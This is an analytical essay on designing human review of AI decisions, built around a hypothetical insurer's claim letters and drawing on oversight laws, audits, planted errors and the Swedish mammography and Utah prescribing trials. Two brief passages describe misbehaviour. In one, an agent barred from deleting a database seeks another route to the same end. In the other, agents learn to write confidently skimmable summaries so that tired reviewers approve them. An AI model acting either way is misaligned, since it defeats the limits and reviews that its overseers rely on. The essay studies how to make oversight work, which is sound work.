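California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making technology used for significant decisions in areas such as hiring, lending and housing. Businesses that already use such technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules give people rights to notice and information and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. They apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A business can therefore avoid them by involving a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

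This standard is close to the conditions for fairly blaming someone, and a person who approves a recommendation without reading it would not meet it. But it gives businesses a reason to claim that their reviewers analyse every case, and outsiders can't easily check that claim without records of what the reviewers opened and for how long.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI systems from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. They must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history and circumstances. Doing this for each patient would take longer than the 1.2 seconds per claim that Cigna's doctors reportedly spent.

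The restriction covers only denials, which makes sense because they can do more harm than approvals. If the AI handled approvals on its own, the insurer's present staff would have just enough time to decide every denial themselves. But an insurer could have a physician sign whatever the AI suggests and say that the physician had considered everything.

| Law | Who must review | Competence | Authority | Time |
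|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027 at the earliest) | People whom the deployer assigns to a high-risk system | Necessary competence and training | Necessary authority, with the means to override and stop the system | Not mentioned |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation, if the affected person asks | Not in the article, but in regulators' guidelines | Not in the article, but in regulators' guidelines | Not mentioned |
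| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Someone whose involvement is "meaningful" | Not defined | Not defined | Not mentioned |
| California privacy rules | A person, if the business wants to stay outside the rules | Able to interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision | Not mentioned |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or other licensed professional | Competent in the specific clinical issues | Makes the decision | No minimum |

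None of these laws sets a minimum time for review, which is understandable because cases differ and reviewers could easily get round a minimum. But lack of time is the main problem for overloaded reviewers. A regulator could instead require organisations to report how many cases each reviewer handles and what share of planted errors they catch.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) questions the whole approach, so more detailed rules wouldn't resolve Green's objections. Green surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Later experiments, in which human review made an AI's decisions worse, tend to support this claim. Second, because the policies assume that people can provide effective oversight, they make it easier for governments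 to adopt flawed systems.

Suppose an agency wants to use unreliable software to decide who receives a benefit. If a rule requires human oversight, the agency can promise that an official will review every case instead of having to defend the software. When the software goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can both blame the official. The rule then shields the software from criticism but doesn't protect the people who apply for benefits. Green's concern is shared outside academia. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a specialist who complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

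Green would instead require institutions to justify a system before they use it, in two stages. First, an agency must show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. An official's presence doesn't count as evidence. Then the public or its representatives must review and approve that justification. The insurer's plan would fail at the first stage, because its reviewers catch only 15% of wrong letters when they skim.

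Green's proposal has drawbacks. Good evidence about a particular kind of review may take months to collect, and meanwhile people remain subject to the existing process and its errors. Public approval could also become a formality, with a committee approving a 200-page file as quickly as the insurer's reviewers approve letters. The proposal is also about governments. A private insurer has no voters, so a regulator would have to approve its process. Still, a regulator that examines one process thoroughly is much more likely to find a fault than a reviewer who rushes through a thousand letters. That is a good reason not to rely on individual reviewers, though I would not abolish them.

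### Whether a human decision has value of its own

Green judges oversight mainly by whether it protects people from bad decisions. Others think a person whose treatment or liberty is at stake should be able to have a human decide, even if a machine would be slightly more accurate.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be people who could themselves face judgement. A clinician who refuses a patient a hip operation, unlike a language model, may need one some day. A human decision-maker can also hear an argument nobody anticipated, make an exception and feel ashamed of a mistake.

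In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq is sceptical of such a right. Huq points out that human decisions are often biased and opaque, and suggests that people would be better off with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. An accurate answer would have been worth more to the patient with the broken wrist than a sympathetic one. But people could have both rights, and a patient who loses may accept the result more readily after somebody has listened.

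The defence also doesn't justify the insurer's present system. A reviewer who approves a denial in two minutes hasn't heard the patient or considered an exception, so the approval provides none of the benefits that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson describe. Their argument supports a system in which people decide fewer cases but consider each one properly, for example on appeal. If patients appealed one in five of the 100 daily denials, a clinician who hadn't seen the AI's answer could decide those 20 cases in about 400 minutes, less than a fifth of the time the insurer now spends on review. Some of the other 80 patients will be too ill or too discouraged to appeal, so the insurer would still need another way to find the wrong denials among them.

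## Designing review that finds errors

Patients who are too ill or too discouraged to appeal depend on the insurer to find its own mistakes. Nobody would rely on a blood test without knowing what share of ill people it detects, and the insurer can treat review the same way, as a test whose catch rate it measures. It can then predict how many errors review will find:

errors found = errors made × share that reach a careful check × catch rate

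If a day's 1,000 letters contain 30 errors and reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the letters they check, carefully checking 210 letters at random finds about 5 errors (30 × 0.21 × 0.8). Hiring more reviewers increases the share of errors that fall in the checked letters, but so does choosing the letters better. If the 210 letters contain 70% of the errors, the same reviewers find about 17 (30 × 0.7 × 0.8) in the same working day.

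Reviewers might also search better, since people miss fewer errors when errors are more common. A tenth of the letters they check would be wrong, compared with 3% in a random sample.

### Choosing the 210

C. K. Chow, an engineer who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the classic rule for sending uncertain cases to a person in papers of 1957 and 1970. If such a machine can't reliably tell whether a mark is a 3 or an 8, it can reject the mark and leave it to a clerk. Chow showed that the machine should do this when its probability of being wrong exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error.

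Rearranged for a single letter, the insurer's earlier test for a worthwhile check has the same form, with the catch rate added because reviewers miss some errors:

chance that the letter is wrong > minutes to check ÷ (catch rate × loss from an error)

For a denial, with a loss of 5,000 minutes, the threshold is 10/(0.8 × 5,000), or 0.25%. For a routine letter, with a loss of 200 minutes, it is 6.25%. With a single confidence cut-off for all letters, reviewers would therefore check too few denials and too many routine letters.

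Far more cases may pass these thresholds than five people can check, so the insurer also has to rank them. The sensible measure is the harm that a minute of checking prevents. These figures are invented, with a catch rate of 80% throughout:

| Case | Chance of error | Loss | Minutes to check | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of an expensive drug | 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 80 | 16 |
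| Denial of a knee scan | 2% | 5,000 | 10 | 80 | 8 |
| Letter with an unusual deadline | 20% | 200 | 5 | 32 | 6.4 |
| Denial that needs a call to the hospital | 6% | 5,000 | 40 | 240 | 6 |

Checking the denial that needs a phone call would prevent the most harm, but it comes last because the reviewer could check four other denials in the same time. The loss from a wrongful denial depends partly on whether it can be reversed. One that the insurer can correct the next morning does the patient little harm, but one that delays a cancer operation may do harm that no later approval can undo.

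Kasneci and Kasneci recommend a coarser version of this for agents. Low-risk actions can run automatically, medium-risk actions need explicit confirmation from a person who is shown the evidence, and high-risk actions need independent verification. They also want the system to record the evidence and the rule that authorised each action, which would help the insurer work out why a letter had skipped review.

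Reviewers probably shouldn't choose which cases they review. Himmelreich (2026) argues in *Humans Out of the Loop* that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, and so follow an AI's advice least when it would help them most. Himmelreich proposes that people commit in advance to deferring to the AI, which makes sense where the AI is better at the difficult cases. But deferring would have been disastrous for the hip patient, whose case was easy for anyone who opened the scan. If a fixed rule selects the cases, people can still review the AI's work without having to judge which cases are difficult.

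### Learning to defer

Chow's rule treats the person as equally useful on every case. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel instead trained a model to account for the strengths and biases of whoever receives the cases it passes on, an approach they called learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed how to train the model jointly with the rule for passing cases on, using examples of the expert's past decisions. If all errors are equally serious, the best rule is to pass a case to the expert when the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

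Suppose the AI is 70% likely to be right about a genetic test and 85% likely to be right about a back injection, while reviewers are right about 60% of genetic tests and 95% of back injections. The injection should go to a reviewer, and the genetic test should go to somebody who knows genetics. A rule based only on the AI's confidence would send the genetic test to a reviewer first, even though the reviewer is less likely than the AI to be right about it.

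The method needs many past cases with known correct answers, and the insurer has few. Much of the early evidence came from simulated experts, who don't get tired or read the AI's suggestion first. With five reviewers, a simple record of which treatments each one judges well might provide most of the benefit.

### Auditing the letters that nobody checked

If the routing works as assumed, the other 790 letters contain 9 errors, a rate of 1.1%. But the insurer can't know this without checking some of them. If an update makes the AI confidently wrong about scanned documents, as in the earlier example, the letters with those errors no longer go to reviewers. Reviewers then find fewer errors, and a manager could easily conclude that the AI has improved.

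A random audit of the unrouted letters guards against this. As with the weekly sample of denials, checking 300 cases gives a 95% chance of finding an error if one in a hundred is wrong. So if auditors check 300 random unrouted letters and find no errors, the insurer can be 95% confident that the error rate among them is below about 1%. By the rule of three, if *n* random cases contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3/*n*.

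A clean audit of 300 letters puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1%, which could still mean about 8 wrong letters a day out of 790. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean letters. Both bounds assume that auditors notice every error. If they catch 80%, the bound after 300 clean letters is 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25%.

Reviewing 15 letters a day takes 150 minutes, about 7% of the reviewers' time, and covers 300 letters in a month of 20 working days. A disease that produces two requests a month will hardly ever appear in such a sample, so the insurer should take extra letters from small groups of patients. It should also take extra letters from the first days after any software update.

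### Planting known errors

An audit measures how many errors the AI makes, but not how many the reviewers miss. To measure that, someone has to plant known errors in the work the reviewers check. Airports have done this with baggage screeners for decades. Software called threat image projection inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag, and the screener finds out immediately whether they caught it.

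Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI output. They call the planted items canaries, and propose that reviewers who miss one take a break, change tasks or retrain. They also suggest testing agents, for example by asking one to summarise a deliberately deleted file and checking whether it reports that it can't. The insurer could have planted an unreadable physiotherapy letter in a test file. If the agent had reported "no record of physiotherapy", the test would have exposed the fault behind the hip denial before it harmed any patient.

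Planted errors also give reviewers a reason to check. In the earlier incentive model, a careful check took the reviewer 6.6 minutes more than it saved, because the insurer traced so few missed errors. But the insurer traces every planted error that a reviewer misses. If a share *q* of the letters contains planted errors, checking saves a further *q* × 0.8 × 600 minutes. For checking to save at least as much time as it takes, *q* has to be at least 6.6/480, or about 1.4%. That is 14 letters in 1,000, or 3 in 210. Allowing for the errors that a skim would catch anyway raises the minimum to about 1.8%.

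The 600-minute penalty in that model would be harsh on careful reviewers, who still miss a fifth of planted errors. A reviewer with 42 letters a day would lose about 70 minutes a day. A smaller penalty would probably be enough, because a reviewer who has a whole day for 42 letters has less to gain from skimming than one who has to check 200 in the same time.

Planting errors has several drawbacks. A planted denial must never reach a patient, so the mailing software has to hold it back after a reviewer approves it. Each one takes ten minutes that could have gone to a real patient. Reviewers may resent being tested in secret, though the insurer can tell them that planted errors exist without revealing which letters contain them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to judge performance, and that Goodhart's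 law applies to such monitoring. A reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting every letter, so the insurer also has to count how many sound letters each person rejects.

Making planted errors realistic is harder. If they look artificial, reviewers learn to recognise them, and the catch rate overstates how well they find real errors. Old denials that patients overturned on appeal, with the names and dates changed, would make better test cases than anything a manager invents, though they include only errors that somebody has found. Airport security had a similar problem. In 2015, undercover US investigators reportedly got mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, years after screeners had started to see fake threats projected onto their X-ray screens. Those tests covered the whole checkpoint, including body searches, while the projected images test only how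 well somebody reads an X-ray.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

The best evidence for selective review comes from breast screening. In many European programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, although the great majority show no cancer. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether AI could decide which images needed a second reader. *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, in The ASCO Post, reports that the trial randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, with 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard double-reading group.

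The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists also used the AI to help detect cancers in the images.

The researchers checked for harm before the trial was complete. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but it was good evidence that AI had not lowered detection.

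The final paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), adds what happened to women after screening. Its main outcome was interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
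|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the whole screening process catches. With AI, it was 80.5%, or 6.4 of the 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women that came to light by the end of the follow-up. Judging by specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, the higher sensitivity did not come from more false alarms. Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

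The 12% fall in interval cancers could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse, and it did. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). AusDoc also reports 21% fewer large tumours among the interval cancers, and 27% fewer of the generally more aggressive types. Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have harmed anyone, and the trial doesn't show whether fewer women died. It also can't separate the effects of routing and of helping radiologists read, since the AI did both.

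The Norwegian study *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* applied two versions of the same software to past mammograms. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5%. But both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Some of those cancers may not have been visible at the time. Even so, a routing system can look excellent on the errors people already catch and do much worse on the ones they miss. The insurer therefore has to judge its routing by the random audit.

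MASAI is encouraging for the insurer, but the insurer's situation differs in two large ways. A radiologist read every image in the trial, whereas nobody would read most of the insurer's letters. The Swedish researchers could also count missed cancers by waiting, because these usually become apparent in time, whereas a wrongful denial may never come to light unless somebody decides the request again.

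### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying a design in which review loosens over time. On 5 October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes acne treatments to adults without a visit to a doctor. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their faces. The AI can choose only from pre-approved treatments applied to the skin, and severe acne is excluded. Review has three stages:

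1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every one afterwards.
3. From then on, a physician reviews only a sample.

Published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), which quotes the company, reports that two physicians independently approve each prescription in the first stage. It describes reviews at least weekly in the second stage and, in the third, a monthly 10% sample plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage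 covers about 500 more patients, which would end it at the 600th patient.

According to ABC News, the first two stages last at least four and eight weeks. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Tying looser review to results is much better than loosening it on a fixed date, but the evidence at each step is thin. An AI that physicians would disagree with in 8% of cases has about an 18% chance of reaching at least 95 agreements in its first 100 cases. And if 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, by the rule of three.

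Agreement is also a weak measure of whether the AI is right, because a physician who sees a proposed prescription may simply go along with it. The company's own medical adviser belongs to the team that oversees the pilot. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations before the pilot, so the AI could do slightly worse and still pass. Planting a few errors in the first stage would show whether the physicians were checking.

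Utah has set different targets for other companies. Legion, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, must reach more than 98% agreement over 250 requests and then more than 99% over the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's page on its AI pilots. In a third pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that Doctronic's AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Those physicians worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. Doctronic's AI must also refer cases that are complex or have conflicting information to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time.

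Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects that such designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". They do, but tired people reviewing continuously can find fewer errors than attentive people reviewing occasionally. The more serious weakness is that the conditions ABC News reports are all for moving the pilot forward. A safe design also needs to specify which results would send it back a stage. Nolla's pilot is too new to provide evidence either way. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot may also raise questions under federal law, which a state cannot waive.

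### Support the reviewer or stop asking for approval

Mitchell and colleagues and Amazon's security leadership agree that repeated approval makes people worse at it. They draw different conclusions.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an agent erodes the attention and skill that oversight needs, so developers and employers have to take supporting the overseer as seriously as improving the agent. They propose that agents finish a logical unit of work and present it as a batch, so that the overseer can judge related actions together. Software would check whatever needs no judgement. Before a consequential approval, the interface might prompt the overseer to identify the assumption behind the decision. Employers would provide breaks, rotate people between tasks, have them do some work without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it.

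They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that authorising an agent's actions differs from judging search results because it means following a plan with many steps while it runs. If developers train agents on people's approvals, there is a further risk that the agents will learn to write more confident, easily skimmed summaries, because tired reviewers approve those.

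Nobody has tested their proposals together, though. One of them, having reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, did not help the physicians in the heart-sound trial. Measures that don't depend on a reviewer being alert at that moment, such as breaks, audits and planted errors, seem the safest choices.

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, says in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* that someone who has to approve an agent's actions over and over starts well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Brandwine compares this to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. Amazon's alternative is "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which person it acted for. Whoever deployed the agent answers for an outage it causes, even if they approved none of its steps.

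Amazon uses several layers of limits on what agents can do. It always forbids some destructive actions, sets maximum permissions for each agent, and uses software to narrow those permissions further for each task. Brandwine admits that none of this is foolproof. An agent that is forbidden to delete a database may look for another way to do the same thing, and Amazon had much better results when it also explained why the action would cause harm.

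Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells services for running agents and gains if customers drop slow human checks. Brandwine may still be right, but Amazon's interest is a reason to look for independent evidence. The Claude Code experiment supports Brandwine's view, since a classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, but it also comes from a company that sells agents.

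Amazon's approach is convincing where somebody can write down the forbidden action in advance, such as deleting a database. That isn't possible for errors of judgement, such as wrongly deciding that physiotherapy has worked. Making somebody answerable for such an error may motivate them to look for it, but they still need time and access to the file. The two positions are therefore more compatible than they sound. Limits can remove the approvals that need no judgement, and Mitchell and colleagues' measures can protect the attention of people who handle the rest. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, also argue that agents need more than a human in the loop, and describe auditing, live monitoring and steering as separate practices.

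### Automated checkers with the same blind spots

A second AI could read all 1,000 letters without getting tired. Its value depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose 10 of the day's 30 errors come from scans that neither system can read, and the checker flags 90% of the other 20. It finds 18 errors, or 60% of the total. If the insurer had tested the checker only on planted errors in readable files, it would have expected the checker to find 27.

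People and language models also tend to make similar errors. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) found a positive correlation between human and model errors on forecasting and social science questions. Telling the model to concentrate on factors others might have missed reduced the correlation but didn't reliably remove it.

Byun and Wilder also prove that the correlation between an AI's errors and a person's matters when the person doesn't know how good the AI's advice is. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the advice is known to carry at least a certain amount of information, the person can use it in a way that is guaranteed to help. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee holds only when the AI is good enough, or the person's own judgement poor enough, to make up for the overlap. Their model covers numerical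 predictions, so it doesn't apply exactly to letters.

The insurer should therefore prefer checkers that use different information. A simple program that compares the documents in a file with those the AI managed to open would have stopped the hip denial. A language model from another company might catch some misreadings, but the insurer should plant errors to measure how many it catches, including errors in files that are hard to read.

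### A complete design for the insurer

The head of claims sets the goal of giving every patient the decision the rules require, sooner than they get it now. Patients' representatives help write the limits, and nobody can loosen one without the agreement of someone who gains nothing from the change. The insurer answers to patients, and inside the company a named executive answers for the process and has the budget and authority to change it.

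Before any letter goes out, a program checks that the policy clause exists, the appeal deadline is right and the AI opened every document in the file. A denial with an unread document goes to a person, however confident the AI is. The five reviewers then divide their 2,100 minutes as follows:

| Work | Cases a day | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Every denial the AI suggests | 100 | 1,000 |
| The approvals where a check prevents most harm per minute | 80 | 800 |
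| Random audit of the remaining letters | 15 | 150 |
| Planted errors | 5 | 50 |
| Phone calls and difficult cases | | 100 |

A person checks every denial because a wrong one does so much harm and because some laws require a qualified person to make the decision. Where the law requires more than ten minutes' work, the insurer will need more staff. If reviewers catch 80% of the AI's wrong denials, the time and harm together average the equivalent of 40 minutes per denial, compared with 70 if people decided alone. That advantage disappears if reviewers catch only 60%.

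Each week, a clinician outside the reviewing team takes 50 denied requests and decides them again without seeing the AI's suggestion or the reviewer's decision. The same clinician decides every suggested denial of urgent treatment before the letter goes out. At 20 minutes a case, the weekly sample alone takes about 17 hours, so the work needs at least another half-time post.

Any reviewer can hold a letter. The clinician and the claims auditor can each stop the AI from suggesting denials, either for a particular treatment or altogether, without asking the head of claims. Both must agree to restart it. A full stop is practical because deciding 100 denials by hand takes about 2,000 minutes. During a full stop, approvals would go out with only the program's checks.

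*Keeping an Eye on AI* suggests software that warns overseers when an important measurement goes out of bounds. The insurer has to choose those bounds before it sees the results, or a manager can explain each bad month away:

| Measurement | Expected | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught, out of 100 a month | 80 | Fewer than 70 | Fewer cases for each reviewer, and retraining on the errors they missed |
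| Planted errors caught in denials, over three months | 80% | Below 60% | People decide denials without the AI |
| Wrongful denials in the clinician's sample of 200 a month | About 1 | 4 or more | The AI stops suggesting denials until somebody finds the cause |
| Errors in the random audit of 300 letters a month | 3 or 4 | 8 or more | Engineers revise the routing, and the audit doubles in size |
| Denials for any one treatment | Last month's number | Twice that number | People decide those requests from the same day |

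Each trigger is a compromise between false alarms and missed faults. If review works as planned, the clinician's sample will contain four or more wrongful denials by chance in about one month in thirty. If reviewers stopped catching anything, it would contain that many in about 85% of months. The random audit is less sensitive. If the error rate in unrouted letters doubled, the audit would find eight or more errors in only about 40% of months, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for a while.

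The insurer should introduce all this in stages, as Utah did. It should start with one type of treatment, with people deciding every request while the AI runs silently. The insurer's triggers would also move a treatment back a stage, which Utah's published conditions don't provide for.

If the 180 letters that reviewers check contain 18 of the day's 30 errors, including all 3 wrongful denials, the reviewers would find about 14, and 15 or 16 wrong letters would still go out. Nearly all would be approvals of treatment that the policy excludes, which cost the insurer money but rarely hurt the patient. About three wrongful denials a week would still reach patients. A sixth reviewer who checked 42 of the remaining letters would find roughly one more error every two days, so the insurer would probably do better to spend that salary on an engineer who can make the software read scans.
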